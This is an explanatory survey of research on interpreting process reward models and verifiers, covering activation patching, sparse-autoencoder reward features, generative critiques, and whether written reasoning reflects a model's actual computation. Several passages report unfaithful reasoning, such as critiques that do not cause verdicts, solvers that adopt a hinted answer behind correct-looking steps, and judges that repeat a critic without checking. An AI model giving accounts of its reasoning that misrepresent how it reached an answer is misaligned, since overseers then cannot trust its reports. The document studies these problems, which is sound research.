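This is good evidence that the heads can change the verdict. But Bertolazzi and colleagues also multiplied the replacement weights by a factor of 3.1 to 3.4, which made them much stronger than in any normal run. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how strongly the heads influence an ordinary verdict.

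### A result that comes too late

When the text stops at the equals sign, all four models continue it with the right sum every time, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain why they fail to catch a repeated wrong number.

To find which layers contain the correct sum, Bertolazzi and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct sum from a hidden state. They used solutions with the wrong number in both places, so the probe couldn't get the correct sum from the text. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probe succeeded only in the higher layers. The other three models showed a similar pattern, though the probe also had some success in the middle layers of Phi-3-Mini, the best of the four at catching repeated errors.

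A middle layer can't use a result that first appears in a higher layer, even at a later token. Attention in layer 12 uses earlier tokens' hidden states from just below layer 12. If the correct sum first appears in layer 22, only the layers above can use it, and by then the middle layers have already compared the written numbers. A model that writes out the sum avoids this problem because the written number becomes input to the first layer.

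The team tested this explanation by creating the missing connection. In the Qwen-2.5-1.5B model, they took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. The paper reports a gain of around 81% in detecting repeated errors, which seems to mean percentage points. Detection of wrong sums that appear only once didn't decline much. The same kind of connection helped the other Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini a lot, but Llama only modestly.

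The gain shows that the later hidden state contains something useful for checking. Based on the probe, this is probably the correct sum, although the hidden state also contains much other information.

These are general language models prompted to judge a whole solution, not PRMs trained on step labels, and the tasks are very simple. But PRMs usually start from similar networks. The small published PRM described at the beginning has the same number of layers and the same hidden state size as the two Qwen models here. Training on step labels might leave the consistency heads in place, strengthen them, or replace them with a real check.

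If a PRM relied mainly on consistency heads, its plots would miss mistakes that the solver carries forward consistently, as solvers usually do. In the pens example, the solver writes 12 + 5 = 18 and later subtracts 18 from 20, so the two totals match and the heads would detect no error. The heads also couldn't explain a score drop at step 2, because the total of 18 has appeared only once by then. A reliable drop at that step would suggest that the PRM has some other way of checking sums.

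### Splitting a score into readable features

Layers and heads are awkward units for an explanation, because one head may do several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to split a hidden state into parts that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's hidden states. In one common version, it works as follows:

1. An encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, one for each "feature".
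2. The autoencoder keeps the largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state as a weighted sum of the remaining features, each of which has its own fixed direction.
4. Training reduces the difference between the original hidden state and the rebuilt one.

Only a few features are active at a time, so researchers hope each one corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language or a closing bracket. Someone then has to read the texts that activate each feature and name it.

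Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such features into a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle of a Llama 3 model, removed all the later layers, and put a linear head directly on the features:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M,

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ its learned weight. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, M is 65,536, and at most 192 features are active for any response. The reward thus splits exactly into a fairly short list of contributions, and GPT-4o wrote a description for each feature.

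The largest SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on a Llama model of the same size and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Its score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the encoder. So the design doesn't seem to make the model worse overall, though the random layer did slightly better on the mathematics part (64.5 against 63.9).

Zhang, Shi and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety-related feature. Rewards for good responses to safety questions rose, while other rewards hardly changed, and they concluded that the features are "causally controllable". This is partly true by construction, because changing wᵢ can only affect responses for which zᵢ isn't zero. The experiment does show that this feature is active mainly on the intended responses, but not what in the text activates it.

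The feature names are the weak point. GPT-4o described one positively weighted feature as being about technical and analytical contexts, and the paper calls it "Calculations and programming". But two of its three printed examples end with a boxed final answer, the usual format in mathematics datasets, so we can't tell from them whether the feature responds to calculations or to boxed answers. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to an already trained reward model and selects its safety features by rating their relevance, so it also depends on correct judgments of what features mean.

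### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how misleading such features can be. They selected 1,000 high-reward solutions ("good reasoning") and 1,000 low-reward ones ("bad reasoning") that a language model had written during reinforcement learning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama 3.1's hidden states for these texts.

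Much of the features' apparent success in separating good reasoning from bad arose because the team selected the features that differed most between the two groups and then measured the separation on the same texts. With only those features, the groups formed clear clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means overlapping ones). With all the features, the score was 0.005.

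The groups also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words, respectively. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section ended properly, and whether there was a boxed answer could distinguish the groups with an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier based on words and short phrases reached 0.83, or 0.75 on solutions outside its training data.

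Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete, but their results support a more cautious version of this claim. When they removed digits and answer-related phrases from the texts, the word-based classifier still reached 0.83. Either the remaining words also reveal whether a solution is complete, or the groups differ in something else, perhaps the type of problem. The features clearly can't be taken as signs of good reasoning, but it is less clear what they do respond to. The team also made no interventions and took the hidden states from an ordinary language model, not a reward model.

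The same confusion could easily arise in a PRM. Several PRMs often give the lowest score in a solution to the step that states the answer. In such a PRM, a feature that separates low-scoring from high-scoring steps might just respond to phrases like "The answer is". Ruling this out requires comparing steps that occur at the same point in a solution, have the same form, and differ only in whether they are correct.

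### Studies that come close to a PRM

No published study seems to have patched a trained PRM or mapped a circuit in one. Nadaf describes work on the internal mechanisms of reward models in general as almost non-existent.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, study a similar case, a verifier for translations of word problems into formal logic. A translation might contain "less than" where the problem requires "greater than" and still give the same result as a correct translation when a program runs it. The verifier answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the translation is right, and its score is the probability of "Yes". They report that they can recover from the verifier's hidden states both whether a translation contains an error and where the error is, even though the verifier wasn't trained on error positions.

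They also trained a PRM on the same 27-billion-parameter model. It distinguished right translations from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.756, compared with 0.961 for their own verifier. Since both started from the same model, the PRM's weaker result must come from its training or how it computes its score, not from a lack of ability in the original model.

Singh and colleagues call their internal analyses diagnostic, not causal. The distinction matters because a probe can find information in a hidden state that the rest of the network never uses. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes such a case in solvers, from a study by Yuan and colleagues. Probes could distinguish correct from incorrect answers using the hidden states, but pushing the hidden states of two models in the "correct" direction didn't consistently improve their accuracy.

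Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, built a reward model that takes the solver's hidden states and attention weights as input instead of its text. To test whether the reward model uses the attention weights, they shuffled those weights and left the hidden states unchanged. For the smaller of two solvers, the share of solution pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell from 78.6% to 62.5%.

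This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of the training taught the model to give lower scores when the attention weights were scrambled. Without that part, shuffling the weights made almost no difference (76.4% before shuffling and 76.2% after), and the model ranked solutions nearly as well as it did with the full training. So the reward model could rank solutions well while hardly using the attention weights, and a test that resembles the training can overstate how much a verifier depends on an input.

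### The missing experiment

It would take a patching experiment on the PRM itself to test whether a wrong sum lowers its score through some kind of check. The pens example suits this because "12 + 5 = 17" and "12 + 5 = 18" differ in a single digit. Qwen's models split numbers into single digits, so the two versions line up token by token.

The saved values would come from the corrected step and replace those in the run on the flawed step, one at a time. The result of each patch is the share of the lost score that it restores, preferably in log-odds because the head is linear on that scale:

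recovery = (patched − flawed) / (corrected − flawed).

If the flawed step scores 0.58, the corrected one 0.93 and the patched one 0.85, the log-odds are 0.32, 2.59 and 1.73, so patching recovers 62% of the log-odds gap between the flawed and corrected steps.

Replacing the changed digit's representation in the lowest layer is the same as correcting the text, and replacing the final hidden state at the marker copies the other run's score. Both patches would fully restore the score without showing how the wrong digit lowers it. The more informative patches are in the layers between, where the digit's effect turns into a lower score. Only the tokens from the changed digit to the marker need testing, because everything before that digit is identical in both runs.

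As with edits to the text, correcting the sum doesn't separate the effect of the error from the effect of the number 18. It is better to take the saved values from the version with a $6 notebook, where "12 + 6 = 18" is correct. If this correct step scores high and one of its saved values restores the flawed step's score, that value must encode more than the presence of an 18.

The experiment would need the usual controls. Patching random components should restore little of the score, and the reverse patch, from the flawed run into the corrected one, should lower it. The components found on one set of problems should also restore the score on problems with different wording and numbers. To look for consistency heads, one could compare runs with an added sentence that repeats the wrong total to runs with one that contradicts it.

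Patching could also help explain the low scores after an error. In the pens solution, step 5 scores 0.08 although it only repeats the result of step 4. One could patch a few components at step 2 that seem to encode the PRM's judgment of the sum, without changing the text, and see whether the score at step 5 rises. If it does, the low score at step 5 comes partly from the check at step 2. Otherwise, the PRM may have detected the problem again later. The patch would have to preserve the network's representation of the total, because if that changed to 17, the PRM could detect a new contradiction in "20 − 18".

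The computing time isn't prohibitive. Nadaf needed about half an hour on one graphics processor to patch all 64 components for one pair of responses, so 200 pairs would take about 100 hours with a model of that size. Several PRMs with published weights are no larger. Repeating the experiment with missing conditions or invalid deductions would be harder, because changing one digit rarely fixes those errors, and a correction may need a whole extra sentence.

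## Do written critiques explain a verdict better than scores do?

Patching a verifier requires access to its weights and a lot of careful work. It would be easier if the verifier wrote down its reasons. Generative PRMs seem to do this, because they write out a check of each step before giving a verdict. A score-only PRM outputs 0.58 for step 2 of the pens solution, while a generative one might write, "The notebook costs $5, and 12 + 5 is 17, not 18. The step is incorrect."

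This critique is more informative than the score because it identifies the mistake and gives the correct total. It also looks like the reason for the verdict, but showing that it is would require separate evidence.

### Writing out the check

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built ThinkPRM, a generative PRM, from models that already write at length before they answer. They prompted one such model to critique solutions from PRM800K and kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of the dataset. Only 625 of these labels mark a wrong step.

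After ThinkPRM has written its critique, the software adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and computes

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

This training raised the F1 of a 14-billion-parameter model from 72.8 to 87.3 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the benchmark of marked first errors, and from 67.8 to 85.7 on the Omni-MATH part. Some of the gain comes from the model giving a usable verdict more often. Before training, 13% to 19% of its critiques contained none, often because the model got stuck in loops, and afterwards only 2.3% lacked one. The team also reports F1 up to 8 points higher than that of score-only PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels.

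These figures apparently don't measure how well a model locates errors, even though ProcessBench was built for that. The untrained model's 72.8 and 67.8 match the paper's figures for a prompt used only to judge whether the whole solution is correct. The team represented the score-only PRM by the score of its last step, which can't locate an error either. ThinkPRM's 87.3 is therefore not comparable with the F1 scores for finding the first error given earlier.

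Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, do report localisation. Their verifier handles each step in three stages:

1. It writes an analysis of the step in words.
2. It writes a short Python program to check the step. The software runs the program and adds the output to the text.
3. It answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct.

The score is the probability of "Yes":

rₜ = P(Yes | x, s₁, …, sₜ, v₁, f₁, …, vₜ, fₜ),

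where x is the problem, the s's are the steps, the v's are the written checks and the f's are the program outputs. The checks are sampled, so a second run on the same solution can produce different checks and different scores. A plot from a single run then shows one draw from a range of possible profiles. Zhao and colleagues reduce this variation by averaging the scores from eight runs.

| Verifier | Written check | Average F1 for the first error |
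|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | none | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | none | 78.3 |
| 7B model trained on GenPRM's labels only | none | 60.0 |
| GenPRM-7B, one run | words and code | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight runs | words and code | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B, one run | words and code | 77.6 |
| GenPRM-32B, eight runs | words and code | 82.6 |

The third and fourth rows give the clearest comparison, because both models learned from the same 23,000 examples. Writing out the check added 15 points. A single run of GenPRM-7B is only 1.7 points better than Qwen's PRM of the same size, which had far more training data.

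GenPRM's labels also differ from ordinary Monte Carlo labels. Zhao and colleagues divided the solver's success rate after a step by its success rate before it, and counted the step as correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. In the pens example, the success rate fell from 8 out of 8 to 3 out of 8 after the wrong sum in step 2. The ratio is 0.375, so this method marks the step as wrong, whereas the usual hard label marked it as correct. Like Qwen, Zhao and colleagues then filtered the solutions for agreement with a judge model, and this removed about half of them.

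### What the error type adds

A PRM can also indicate the type of mistake without writing a critique. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained PathFinder-PRM, which runs twice on each step. The first run outputs two labels, one for mathematical errors and one for consistency with the question and the earlier steps. The second run takes these labels as additional input and outputs the score.

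The score is meant to be high only if the step is free of errors and a good way forward. Steps that OpenAI's labellers marked neutral therefore count against the solution here, although Lightman and colleagues counted them as positive. The table shows ideal labels for three invented lines that could follow "4 × 3 = 12" in the pens problem.

| Line | Mathematics | Consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
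| 12 + 5 = 18 | wrong | fine | low |
| The pens cost $10, and 10 + 5 = 15 | fine | wrong | low |
| 12 is an even number | fine | fine | low |

All three lines would be red in a plot of the scores. The types show the reader that the first line has a bad sum, the second conflicts with the previous step, and the third has no error to look for.

PathFinder-PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench was 69.5 when its first run predicted the two error types, and 67.0 when that run predicted only whether there was an error. On PRMBench, which sorts errors by kind, the difference was just 0.4 points. Neither comparison measures how often the predicted type is right. The training labels for the types are also weaker than those for the errors, because in the PRM800K data people decided that a step was wrong, but another language model decided which type of error it was.

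The second run receives the full text of the step as well as the types, so its score might not depend on the types. To test this, one could change "wrong" to "fine" by hand and see whether the score rises. If it didn't, the type would not be a reason for the score.

### Right verdicts and right reasons

Suppose a generative PRM correctly rejects step 2 of the pens solution. There are at least three ways this could have come about:

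- It writes that 12 + 5 is 17, not 18, and rejects the step because of this.
- It writes that the notebook's price should be subtracted instead of added. The verdict is right, but the reason is false.
- It writes that 12 + 5 is 17, not 18, but the network had already settled on a rejection because an 18 looked unusual. It would have rejected the step whatever it wrote.

A careful reader can catch the false reason but can't tell the first and third critiques apart, because they are identical. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, both are plausible but only the first is faithful.

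Training does little to rule out bad reasons in these verifiers' critiques. Khalifa and colleagues compared the verdicts in their critiques with human labels but didn't check the arguments, and they acknowledge in a footnote that "spurious chains may still exist". A critique that attributes the error to the subtraction would have passed. GenPRM's filter also compares only labels.

It is also plausible that the network often has a verdict before it writes anything. The model in the table that was trained on GenPRM's labels without written checks still reached an F1 of 60.0, and GenPRM may well have the same ability to judge steps directly.

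Two examples in the ThinkPRM paper show that a critique can be only loosely connected to its verdict. In one, a judge model without the extra training generates a critique that questions several steps of a solution and calls the argument rushed, but accepts the solution because the answer seems right: "I'll say yes, but with some reservations." In the other, ThinkPRM checks a calculation of a solid's surface area and labels all four steps correct. Only after the labels does its critique mention that cutting a solid can change its surface area, and it concludes that the result still holds. This later text can't have contributed to the labels.

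Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM labels one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to reject later steps. They call this step label interference. A critique of step 4 may therefore partly result from the verdict on step 2, even if it is worded as a fresh check. Some of this is reasonable, since later steps often depend on the mistake. But if the first rejection was wrong, the later critiques may explain errors that don't exist.

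### Judges who check and judges who repeat

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers some evidence, from a related setting, on how often a judge that gives the right verdict has actually checked the answer. A strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In some versions, a critic also tells the judge whether it agrees with the answer and why.

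The team used a questionnaire to review the judges' written reasoning. One question was whether the judge had done its own derivation or had only repeated the other models' claims. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Judge | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
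| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

Each figure is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, so it could be off by 10 points or more, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is far larger than that. When shown the critic's opening, this judge did its own checking in only 16% of its correct verdicts. Adding the critic made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have shown that it had largely stopped checking.

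Verdicts without a check may still be well explained. If a judge's stated reason for rejecting a program is that the critic found an input on which the program fails, that may be the actual reason. The explanation would then be faithful, though the judge's agreement would add little evidence beyond the critic's claim. The review classifies only what the judges wrote, so it can't detect a correct derivation that didn't affect the verdict.

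Asking judges for more written checking doesn't always help. The original instructions told the judges to work through an example and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. In one group of cases where the proposer and critic agreed, Qwen3.5-35B overruled them and tended to rely on invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. When Elasky and colleagues removed those two instructions and two others, the judge's F1 rose by about 8 points in the versions without a critic and hardly changed in the others.

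### Information that doesn't reach the words

A network can represent a fact correctly while writing something false about it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small language models to explain a piece of code and then write a set of short claims in a fixed format. They added a training penalty that made the correct claims easy for a simple classifier to read from the explanation's hidden states. The classifier's agreement with the correct claims reached 98.6%.

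One input was selection sort, which sorts a list in time proportional to the square of the list's length. The model's fixed-format claims were right, but its explanation began, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", and gave a running time proportional to the length. Across the reviewed examples, the explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

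The result is less surprising given that the team deliberately trained the models on explanations that didn't match the code. We can't infer from it how often an ordinary generative PRM writes something that conflicts with its hidden states. But it does show that a critique can be wrong even when a probe finds the correct information in the model's hidden states. For example, a probe might recover from a PRM's hidden states that step 2 contains a wrong sum, while the critique attributes the error to something else.

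A simpler experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence on whether critiques cause verdicts. The models read a made-up problem, wrote a rationale and then stated a claim. Without the extra penalty, a model learned to state the right claim every time, but the hidden states of its rationale carried little information about that claim. When Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced those hidden states with ones from another example, the claim changed to match that example in 31% of cases, compared with 73% to 89% for models trained with the penalty. The model trained without the penalty had mostly learned to bypass its rationale. These are tiny networks on an artificial task, but nothing in the usual training of a generative PRM prevents the same shortcut.

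One way to try to close the shortcut is to use a network like the one the paper describes, in which the claim can draw on the explanation but not on the original input. In a PRM built this way, information about step 2 could reach the verdict only through the critique. But the hidden states at the critique's words can carry information from the step that the words don't express, so the verdict could still depend on more than the words. A stricter design would give a second model only the printed critique and have that model decide the verdict. The critique would then determine the verdict, but we still wouldn't know why the first model wrote it.

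### Testing a stated reason

GenPRM allows a rough test of whether its code affects its verdicts, because parts of the check can be withheld. With eight runs, GenPRM-7B had an F1 of 79.3 when it wrote only the analysis in words, 79.9 when it also wrote code that nobody ran, and 80.5 when it received the output as well. Since these differences are small, the model would probably have given the same verdict without the program in most cases, and a failed program followed by "No" doesn't necessarily mean that the failure caused the verdict. But Zhao and colleagues did see the model that wrote their training examples correct its analysis when the output contradicted it.

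One could also edit the critique. If replacing "12 + 5 is 17, not 18" with "12 + 5 is 18, as stated" changes the verdict to "correct", the words can influence the verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the verdict may not depend on the critique, or the verifier may have detected that the new critique is false.

RewardExplainer, the system by He and colleagues described earlier, avoids this problem by editing the text being judged instead of the explanation. A separate model writes the reasons, so they are only hypotheses about which properties the reward model rewards.

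The team then used these results to train an explainer to prefer reasons that had passed both tests, adding the stated property and removing it, over reasons that hadn't. For one reward model, this raised the share of reasons that passed from 32% to 48% with the smallest explainer. Across three reward models and three explainers, the trained versions reached 38% to 48%, so most of their reasons still failed the test they were trained for.

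RewardExplainer compares whole responses. To apply it to the steps of a solution, one would need to change several things:

- The comparison should be between two possible next steps that follow the same earlier steps. Otherwise a difference in score could come from the earlier text.
- Each edit should change only the stated property. For the reason "the sum is wrong", one would correct the sum in the faulty step and put a wrong sum into the correct one. A reason such as "this contradicts step 1" is better tested by editing step 1 and leaving the scored step alone.
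- The new score should come from the end of the edited step, before any later step. To explain a low score at step 4, one would also have to decide which of the lines in between should change.
- The change in score should be larger than the change from an irrelevant edit of similar size.
- A generative PRM writes a new critique each time, so its scores need averaging over several runs before and after the edit.

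Even then, the test would still need the controls described earlier, such as a different wrong total.

### Checking the claims instead of the cause

For someone marking homework, how the verifier reached its verdict may not matter much. Anyone can check the critique's claim that 12 + 5 is 17, and if it is true, step 2 is wrong. Code can be checked too, since a program that adds 12 and 5 will print 17 on any computer, even if the verifier wrote it only to justify a rejection it had already made.

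The argument for critiques is strong when the goal is to locate errors. A low score, such as 0.19, gives the reader a step to look at, and a critique adds a specific claim to test. This should help most when many flags are false alarms, because the reader can dismiss a flag if its stated reason is wrong. Critiques can also help a solver. Zhao and colleagues found that solvers improved their answers more when they revised them with GenPRM's critiques than with their own, though the comparison doesn't show how much naming the faulty step alone would have helped.

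The argument works less well for steps that the verifier accepts. In a training example from Khalifa and colleagues, a solution divides 32 by 4 to get 8, and the critique just repeats the calculation and calls it accurate. The calculation is accurate, but a critique like this would read the same beside a wrong step that the verifier had missed, so the reader has to check the solution itself to find missed errors.

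Rerunning code has a similar limit, because it confirms only what the code tests. If the verifier misreads the notebook's price as $6, its program will check whether 12 + 6 is 18 and correctly print "True". The reader still has to compare the program with the problem. This is easy for pens and notebooks, but for a step in an olympiad proof it can be as hard as checking the step itself.

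## Do the scores show how the solver reached its answer?

A critique can help a reader see what is wrong with a step, but like a score, it is about the written solution. A PRM runs its own computation on the finished text, so it has no access to the solver's hidden states, even if a team builds it by retraining the solver.

PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels are a partial exception, since their scores estimate how often a particular solver would succeed if it continued from a given point. But these scores don't show how the solver arrived at the lines it has already written.

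A perfect PRM would therefore find every flaw in the text. It would find flaws in the solver's computation only to the extent that the text matches that computation. There is some reason to expect a match, because the solver's earlier steps are part of its input when it writes new ones. Once it has written "12 + 5 = 18", later steps can use the 18. But the question also remains in the input, and the solver can compute things that it never writes down.

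### When the text and the computation differ

Suppose a solver gets the pens problem with a note that a classmate's answer was $3, and it adopts that answer. It then writes 4 × 3 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17 and 20 − 17 = 3. Every step is correct and should get a high score. A reader who concludes that the solver found the answer through this arithmetic would be wrong, and might be surprised when it fails on the next problem, which has no note.

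A PRM can also flag a real error in the text that didn't affect the answer. For example, a solver might write "12 + 5 = 18" in step 2, then "20 − 17 = 3", and give the right answer. The PRM would be right to flag step 2, but the solver subtracted 17 rather than 18, so it must have got the 17 in some other way.

One way to test whether an answer depends on the steps is to insert a mistake into them and have the solver answer again. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes this test, called Adding Mistakes, among its baselines. If the answer stays the same, the altered step may not have mattered, or the solver may have relied on the original step and silently corrected the mistake.

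Step scores can also give an indirect clue about the solver, as in the pens solution with the unused 18. If a solution contains an uncorrected error but still reaches the right answer, the answer probably didn't follow from the written steps, though two errors can cancel out. Some researchers have used PRMs in this way to detect unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues object that correctness and faithfulness are different. The solver that copied the classmate's answer wrote nothing false, so there was no error to flag. Conversely, a solver that adds 12 and 5 incorrectly and writes down the result it got has given a faithful account of a mistake.

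### How much do the written steps matter?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. They cut the chain off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. With the complete chain of T tokens, this probability is p_T. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

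CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else.

If the solver of the pens problem gives "3" a probability of 0.95 from the question alone, and this never changes, the CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first 80% of the tokens and 0.95 after that, the divergence over those first 80% is 0.62 (with logarithms to base 2), and the CIR is 0.8 × 0.62, or about 0.50.

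The team also measured whether the written reasoning is enough to determine an answer. They removed the final answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another language model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times.

The main results are for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, which the team trained on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems that a program can grade. They chose tasks the model could partly solve before training. CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in CIR.

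Yu and colleagues conclude that where CIR is near zero, the model's answer is effectively fixed before it starts to write. Cutting the text off shows that the model could reach its answer without the text, but it may still have used the text when it was there. A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They trained the same model to answer with no written reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this model was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate.

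In one of the tasks with low values, the model has to transform a matrix by mirroring, cropping and similar operations. Its accuracy improved while its written reasoning shrank to a general plan with few intermediate results. Such a plan may contain no false statements, so a PRM trained to judge correctness could score it highly even though it hardly shows how the model got the answer.

These findings may not apply equally to the mathematics that PRMs usually grade. The eight near-zero tasks that the team studied further are mostly logic puzzles and algorithmic exercises, and CIR rose on some mathematical tasks, including one in geometry. The models are also small. Because CIR is an average over the whole chain, a high value doesn't show that any particular step mattered.

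The gap also depends on training. On the eight near-zero tasks, the team first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model and then applied the same reinforcement learning. CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Adding CIR to the reward also raised CIR, without lowering final accuracy. Rewarding a solver with PRM scores wouldn't obviously have this effect, since a correct step that the solver never uses would score as high as one it relies on.

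### Judging a step from the solver's internals

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, try to detect errors from what happens inside the solver. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), needs full access to the network. They therefore couldn't use PRM800K, which has only text and labels, and had to generate new solutions with their own solver, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The method has four stages:

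1. They replace each of the solver's MLPs with a transcoder. This is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it learns to imitate what the MLP does to that input. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a token.
2. They draw an attribution graph for the step. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most probable next tokens. A weighted arrow from one node to another estimates how much the first contributed to the second. The algorithm starts from the probable next tokens and works backwards along the strongest connections.
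3. They prune the graph until it retains about 80% of the total influence on the output, and describe what is left with a list of numbers.
4. A classifier, made up of many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

The third stage has three kinds of numbers. Some are overall figures, such as how many features are active and how certain the solver is of its next token. Others describe how strongly the features are active, how much influence they have, and which layers they are in. The rest describe the shape of the graph, such as how densely connected it is and how short the path is from question to output.

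The solver worked on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions such as (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), and GSM8K word problems. For the first two, the team kept only the steps that a larger language model and a program gave the same correctness label. The GSM8K labels come from the language model alone. Four authors checked about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps and agreed with the model's labels on 84%. Most disagreements were about steps after a first error, and the team removed all such steps from the data.

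The table gives AUROCs (0.5 is chance) for CRV, the best of five methods based on the solver's output probabilities, and the best of five based on its hidden states.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Best method using output probabilities | Best method using hidden states | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.536 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.694 | 0.925 |
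| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.565 | 0.702 |

CRV is clearly ahead on all three tasks, but it isn't accurate enough to find errors reliably. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones too. In 10,000 steps, it would correctly flag about 114 and wrongly flag more than 3,600. On GSM8K, it would have to flag 80% of the correct steps.

The comparison also leaves out PRMs. The methods that Zhao and colleagues call "black-box" use output probabilities to measure the solver's confidence and don't check the text. The results therefore don't show that attribution graphs find errors better than a PRM does. For the arithmetic expressions, a simple program can check any written sum perfectly.

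The hidden-state methods may be weaker than they need to be. Two of them, probes that use the average hidden state over a step, worked best at layer 0 on both the Boolean and the GSM8K data. Layer 0 represents the tokens before any layer has processed them, so the probes were probably detecting which words and numbers occur in a step, not the solver's computation.

Most of the signal CRV detects seems to come from which features are active and how strongly, and less from how they are connected. Removing the numbers about the graph's shape lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing those about the strength and influence of features lowered it to 0.883. The team nevertheless describes what CRV detects as "structural fingerprints" of errors.

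### Transfer between tasks

A classifier trained on one task usually does much worse on another.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks arise from different patterns of computation. That is possible, but the graphs of correct steps presumably differ between tasks too. A word problem has more varied text than a Boolean expression, which could change the number of active features whether or not the step contains an error. A classifier that had learned what is normal for one kind of text would then fail on another, even if errors in the two tasks had something in common.

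### Before and after the step

The team also compared graphs from the last token before the step with graphs from the step's last token.

| Task | Graph before the step | Graph after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.687 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic | 0.860 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.702 |

In CRV, the later graph traces how the solver chooses the first token after the step, because the solver's output at any token predicts the next one. By then the step is already part of the solver's input, so if the graph looks unusual, the solver may be responding to an error in the text, much as a PRM does. The text of the step can't affect the earlier graph, because the solver hasn't written the step yet.

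The later graph is better in only five of the nine comparisons (three measures on each of three tasks), although the paper reports a clear and consistent advantage for it. On GSM8K, the AUROC is practically the same for both graphs, so waiting until the solver had written the step did not noticeably help the classifier.

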